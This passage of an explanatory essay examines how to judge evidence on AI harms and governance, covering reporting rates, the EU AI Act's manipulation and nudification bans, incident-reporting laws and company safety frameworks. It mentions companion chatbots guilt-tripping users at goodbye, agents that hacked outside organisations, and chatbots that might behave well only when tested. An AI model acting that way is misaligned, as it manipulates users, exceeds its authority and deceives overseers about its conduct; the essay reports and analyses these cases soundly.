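A hospital might similarly announce that it has found no evidence that tumour-detection software has weakened its doctors' skills. The following questions would help to establish what that means:

- Did anyone test the doctors without the software?
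- Did the hospital have results from before it introduced the software, or from similar doctors who never used it?
- Was the test large enough? If a doctor's detection rate fell from 28% to 22%, comparing 100 examinations before with 100 after would miss the decline about 84% of the time. With 1,000 examinations in each period, it would miss it about 13% of the time.
- Did the test last long enough, and did it include the people most at risk, such as trainees who had learned the job with the software?
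- Did the hospital decide in advance what result would count as a decline?
- Who held the results, and would they have published bad ones?

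## Judging laws and safety policies when the evidence is uneven

A law that reduces harm can look like a failure if it also improves reporting. In a hypothetical country, chatbots seriously manipulate 1,000 people a year, but only 2% of cases reach the public record, so an analyst counts 20. A new law then bans the worst tactics and makes companies report complaints. The number of real cases falls to 800, but 10% are now recorded, so the analyst counts 80. The law has prevented a fifth of the harm, yet recorded cases have quadrupled.

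The count would have fallen only if the reporting rate had stayed below 2.5%, since 2.5% of 800 is 20. A law that prevents a fifth of cases therefore looks like a success only if the reporting rate rises by less than a quarter. When almost no cases are recorded to begin with, nearly any serious effort to find them will raise the rate by more than that.

A useless law can look good for the opposite reason. If real cases rise from 1,000 in the year before the law to 1,500 in the year after, but only one in 1,000 is ever recorded, an analyst should expect one recorded case in the first year and one or two in the second. If cases are recorded independently, there is about an even chance that the second year's count is no higher than the first's, and a 22% chance that it is zero, in which case a minister could truthfully say that no cases have been recorded since the law took effect.

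One check is to count cases serious enough to be recorded with or without the law. If deaths linked to chatbots fall while reports of milder cases multiply, better reporting probably explains the increase, although a fall from 10 deaths to 8 could easily be chance. This check doesn't work for a slow loss of skill, which rarely leads to a death that anyone would trace to software. Surveys that use the same questions before and after the law can help with harms that people notice, because the results don't depend on the companies' new duty to report.

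### How records shape priorities

Recorded cases also influence what a government does next. Suppose biased hiring tools and manipulative chatbots each harm 1,000 people, but 10% of the bias cases are reported and only 1% of the manipulation cases. A regulator who knows of 100 cases of bias and 10 of manipulation may well set up a complaints line for bias and train inspectors to recognise it. If this doubles the reporting rate for bias, next year's counts will be 200 and 10, although neither harm has become more common. The wider gap will then seem to confirm the regulator's choice.

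Something similar may be happening in the European Union (EU). The AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and of "high-risk" systems, which must meet extra requirements. The first review, the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), drew on member states' opinions, a public consultation and 3,791 incidents in the OECD's monitor from January 2024 to May 2025. The Commission acknowledged that the monitor is incomplete.

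It identified a possible gap in the law on software that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. It marked companion chatbots and addictive design only for further monitoring, partly because it thought existing bans already covered the worst cases.

The Commission's reasoning about software for independent study shows the loop more clearly. The Commission concluded that most such software is less risky than the systems already on the high-risk list, partly because it had found no incidents. But a pupil who slowly gets worse at maths would rarely appear in an incident database. Because the software stays off the list, its makers won't have to report serious incidents to regulators, and the next review may again find none.

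The consultation had a similar weakness, because the European Commission counted everyone who skipped the question about new bans as satisfied with the existing ones. Just over 10% of the 547 respondents proposed new bans.

The loop doesn't fully determine what governments do. Many of the incidents involved political disinformation, yet the Commission only flagged that for monitoring too. Sexual deepfakes do grave harm to identifiable people and might deserve priority even if every harm were perfectly documented. The Commission also acted on companion chatbots four months after the review, when it proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. The act would forbid companions open to minors from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths had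 probably helped to make that subject urgent, whereas no comparable cases have drawn attention to software for independent study.

### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

The AI Act's ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* breaks the ban into four conditions, and a regulator has to show that all four are met. The table applies them to the companion app that pleads with a recently divorced man at bedtime.

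| Condition | Proof it needs | The companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sells, supplies or uses the system in the EU | Sales or download records | Easy |
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Repeated tests, or logs that show a pattern | Fairly easy |
| The technique aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect, by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Evidence of the aim, or a comparison with people who didn't face the technique | Possible with the company's data |
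| The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Evidence about health, money or safety, often over months | Hard |

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique to the behaviour and the behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this as a fifth condition.

People disagree about whether a regulator has to prove intent. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, argues that "purposeful" manipulation requires it, and that intent is hard to prove if a chatbot picked up the behaviour in training. But the European Commission says in its guidelines that the ban also covers systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. That reading would make the companion app much easier to prosecute, although the guidelines don't bind the courts. A company could still argue that the pleading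 was incidental and that it had taken proper precautions.

The ban can also apply when people know that someone is trying to influence them but can't resist, so an open guilt trip may qualify.

A regulator could use an experiment like the one on farewells by De Freitas and colleagues to show that the app affects behaviour. It is less clear that staying for an extra minute or so is a "material" distortion, which under the guidelines has to go beyond minor influence and lawful persuasion. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the target group, but they may consider a particular person if the manipulation is personalised.

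Showing significant harm is probably the largest obstacle. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Future of Privacy Forum lists severity, cumulative effects, scale, duration, reversibility and the victim's vulnerability among the factors that matter. A year of short sleep might count, since the guidelines mention insomnia as a possible result of addictive design, though a single short night almost certainly would not. To prove such harm, a regulator would need to follow the same users for a long time and compare them with others who slept badly for other reasons.

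Some political manipulation may fall outside the ban. Goutbeek points out that voting for a different party doesn't in itself harm the voter, even if a chatbot changed thousands of votes and gave its owner a great deal of power.

A related ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness after a divorce doesn't obviously fit, so the man's case would have to rely on the general ban.

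The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only on 2 August 2026. National authorities handle most of the enforcement, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. In August 2026, Denmark had still not appointed a national supervisor, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states compared their experience with the banned practices at a meeting on 18 November. No fine or formal case under the manipulation ban appears to have become public by early December.

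Four months without a public case is weak evidence of whether the ban works. Companies may be complying, regulators may lack staff or data, or the ban's conditions may be too hard to prove. Anyone who cites the lack of cases as evidence that the ban has succeeded or failed has to rule out the other explanations.

### A ban that is easier to prove

The EU's new ban on "nudification" software applies from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). By contrast, this ban doesn't require significant harm or distorted behaviour (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A regulator can act against a maker if the software was built to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Otherwise, the regulator has to show that the software can readily produce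 such images and lacks adequate safeguards.

An inspector could collect much of that evidence in an afternoon by testing the software with images of a consenting colleague. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission was already asking Google, Apple and Meta how such apps reach people through their platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). If the nudification ban leads to ten fines in its first year and the manipulation ban leads to none, much of the gap could be due to what regulators have to prove in each case. The fines alone wouldn't show that sexual deepfakes are more common than manipulation, or that companies obey the manipulation ban better.

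The proposed KIDS Act would similarly lower the burden of proof for emotional dependence, because it concerns how a chatbot is designed and doesn't require proof that a particular child was seriously harmed. Roeingh asks how a company could test for dependence that may only emerge over time. A rule against specific features, such as pleading when a child says goodbye, would be easier to check, but companies could replace those features with ones the rule didn't mention. The proposal protects minors, so it wouldn't help the divorced man unless companies changed their products for adults too.

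### What incident-reporting laws leave out

Laws that require companies to report incidents could improve the record, but they mostly cover sudden or very serious harm. The table is based on the amended AI Act and the summary by Mengesha and colleagues.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Who receives the report | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | National authorities | High-risk rules postponed |
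| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | The same kinds of serious incident | The Commission's AI Office | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | State government | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few developers of the most advanced models | Much the same as in California | State government | Starts in 2027 |

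In July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The reporting duty in the first row will probably have little effect until then, since it applies only to high-risk systems.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's and includes harm that a system causes indirectly. It covers bias better than lost agency, because unlawful discrimination can count as a breach of fundamental-rights law, while no item in the definition mentions a loss of skill or judgment.

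The companion app is mostly outside the EU's reporting rules, because companion chatbots aren't on the high-risk list unless they also do something that is on it, such as reading emotions from a user's face or voice. The company that supplies the underlying model might have to report a suicide, but it wouldn't have to report lost sleep or growing dependence, however many users they affected.

The doctor who looks less carefully for tumours is also unlikely to appear in a report, because serious harm to a patient would count but her loss of skill would not. The Act does not cover military systems at all.

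The threshold in California is much higher. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Slight harms to a million people would not meet that definition. State laws on companion chatbots cover some of the harms SB 53 leaves out, but mainly for users in crisis.

Even the reports that companies file may never reach the public. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them, and that California and New York don't require public disclosure. A law could therefore produce hundreds of reports without an outside analyst seeing any change in the public record. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, say that California's law also creates a hotline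 for reports from the public. They also list China and South Korea among the places with reporting rules, and say that China requires AI services to give users a way to report problems.

Rules on human oversight address lost agency more directly, but they are easy to satisfy on paper. On 16 November 2026, two groups of advisers to the European Commission called for "meaningful human oversight" and the protection of human agency. In response, DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) describes an invented housing clerk who may change any place in a ranking of 200 applicants but has forty minutes to check it, or 12 seconds per applicant. A regulator who asks only whether a human reviews the list would find full compliance. Planting a few errors in the list and counting how many the clerk catches would be a much better test.

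### Manipulation in the EU code and in company policies

The EU also has a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. According to Goutbeek, the definition includes multi-turn influence that people can't reasonably detect, which is much closer to subtle manipulation than anything in the incident laws.

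The code has two gaps for companion apps. Its wording focuses on people who use AI to persuade or deceive others, so it is unclear whether it covers a chatbot that persuades or deceives its own user. The relevant duties also apply only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power, although people formed intense attachments to older, weaker models.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate the developers of these models, order changes and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The first test of the rules concerns OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked outside organisations (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*).

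Uuk reports that the Commission has asked both companies how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU and what has changed since. That may well be the right priority for a small team, but it means a lack of action on manipulation in 2026 is weak evidence of whether companies are managing it well.

Companies' safety policies differ on whether manipulation belongs among the most serious risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tracks and tests for before it releases a model. Persuasion was one of them until April 2025, when OpenAI removed it. The company said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

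The revised framework also limits tracking to risks that are, among other things, severe, measurable, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. A harm that builds up gradually in many people would be unlikely to meet that standard, however large the total harm.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability thresholds at which a model may need extra safeguards. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company said the change built on its research into how AI manipulates people.

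This does not show that Google DeepMind's users face less manipulation. A bedtime plea would fall far below the company's threshold. Google DeepMind has tested manipulation by its models in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of emotional attachment, and in October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests before new releases.

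Both companies have also signed the EU code, so OpenAI has agreed to assess harmful manipulation even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. Comparing the two companies' users would require repeating the same test on both products in ordinary use. The code won't necessarily produce such data. Mengesha and colleagues note that the code requires developers to monitor their models after release but doesn't specify how to analyse the results.

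### Proposed remedies and their costs

Regular prevalence surveys would reduce the dependence on news, but they have to be large. If a harm affects 1% of adults and a law cuts that to 0.8%, researchers would need about 35,000 people in each of two surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. (This uses the same formula as the earlier example of chatbots and political opinion.) The first survey has to happen before the law takes effect, so governments would have to pay for it while the harm still looked minor.

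Giving researchers access to company data would help with harms that users don't notice. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers some access to data from very large online platforms and search engines, but Goutbeek doubts that the Act covers standalone chatbots. ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million average monthly users in the EU by October 2025, well above the threshold for the Act's strictest rules. Applying those rules to the search feature would still not cover the conversations in which people confide in the chatbot.

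Goutbeek also describes a rule that seems counterproductive. Researchers who want to study how a chatbot affects psychiatric patients would have to register it and get it approved as a medical device, even though those patients can already use it freely at home. Exempting research would do little harm, provided that ethics committees still reviewed the studies.

Laws could require companies to disclose harms to the public as well as to investors. But a company that looks hard for harm will report more of it than one that doesn't look. Requiring every company to run the same test, such as sending its chatbot 1,000 standard goodbye messages and publishing the share of manipulative replies, would make the figures fairer. A company might then train its chatbot to behave well only when users say goodbye, so the test would have to change from year to year.

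Fines can discourage honest reports. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear punishment tend not to volunteer their mistakes. American aviation partly solves this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity, run a confidential reporting system. The drawback of separating learning from accountability is that a government has to run two systems and decide what information they may share. Regulators may also have a reason not to ask for reports, since a long list of incidents can make them look bad.

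Pesticides may be a closer comparison for diffuse harms, because their effects also spread over many people who don't know the cause. Wei and Heim describe a network in which doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and farm workers contribute information. Therapists, teachers and helplines might play the same role for chatbots. They would notice some harms that neither the user nor a journalist reports, though they would also blame AI for some problems it didn't cause.

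Goutbeek proposes an independent body that would test companion chatbots and publish ratings, modelled on the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP. After the Rover 100 received one star in 1997, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. In later research, the proportion of serious injuries in real crashes was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. This is encouraging, but cars with different ratings may also differ in age, size or driver.

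The analogy with crash-test ratings is weaker for emotional dependence. A crash test takes seconds and resembles the event it is meant to predict, while dependence may take months to develop and may vary from person to person. Car buyers also want to survive a crash, but some users may prefer the chatbot that flatters them most. Ratings would probably work best for specific behaviour, such as pleading or bad responses to a user in crisis.

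Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to its staff's, could examine what public tests miss. They could check whether manipulative replies go mainly to lonely users, or review the company's unpublished experiments. According to an open letter summarised by Uuk, the EU's most demanding rules rely on developers' own declarations, and the EU needs the capacity to verify them. Embedded evaluators would help with that if they could publish unfavourable findings and choose their own questions, but they would add much less if the company decided what they examined. They are also expensive and scarce, so a small maker of companion apps is unlikely to have any.

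### The privacy objection

Every remedy that uses real conversations raises a privacy objection, because people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. Suppose that 1,500 of a million conversations involve real manipulation. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 11,300 conversations, nearly 10,000 of them harmless. If staff read the flagged conversations, they would mostly be invading the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the harm. Users who knew this might stop asking for help, which could do more damage than the manipulation.

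The objection is a good reason to prefer methods that expose fewer private conversations. Tests with invented users expose none, so they are the best starting point for studying obvious tactics, even though chatbots may treat simulated people differently. For harms that depend on a long relationship, researchers can recruit volunteers who agree to share their chats, or have software produce counts without showing anyone the text, as Anthropic largely did in its study of disempowerment. Volunteers may differ from other users, and counts are harder for outsiders to check, but these drawbacks seem acceptable when the alternative is routinely reading private conversations.

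The amended AI Act already makes this kind of compromise for bias. It allows developers to process sensitive personal data, such as information about health or ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they must restrict access and delete the data afterwards (Osborne Clarke). The provision doesn't cover manipulation or dependence, so a company that wants to check whether its chatbot exploits depressed users needs another legal basis. This is another reason the evidence on bias may keep improving faster. Lawmakers could extend the provision with the same limits, but this would let companion-app companies analyse the very information that could make manipulation more effective.

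### A checklist for claims about governance

Someone who reads that a harm is well or badly governed can ask:

- Does the claim rest on recorded cases or on an estimate of real ones?
- Did the law, or press coverage of it, change how many cases people report?
- Did the number of people using the technology change over the same period?
- If the law had failed completely, would any record show it?
- Is the rule in force, does it apply to this product, and does anyone have the power and staff to enforce it?
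- What would a regulator have to prove, and who holds that evidence?
- Is the claim about what a policy promises or about what happened to people?
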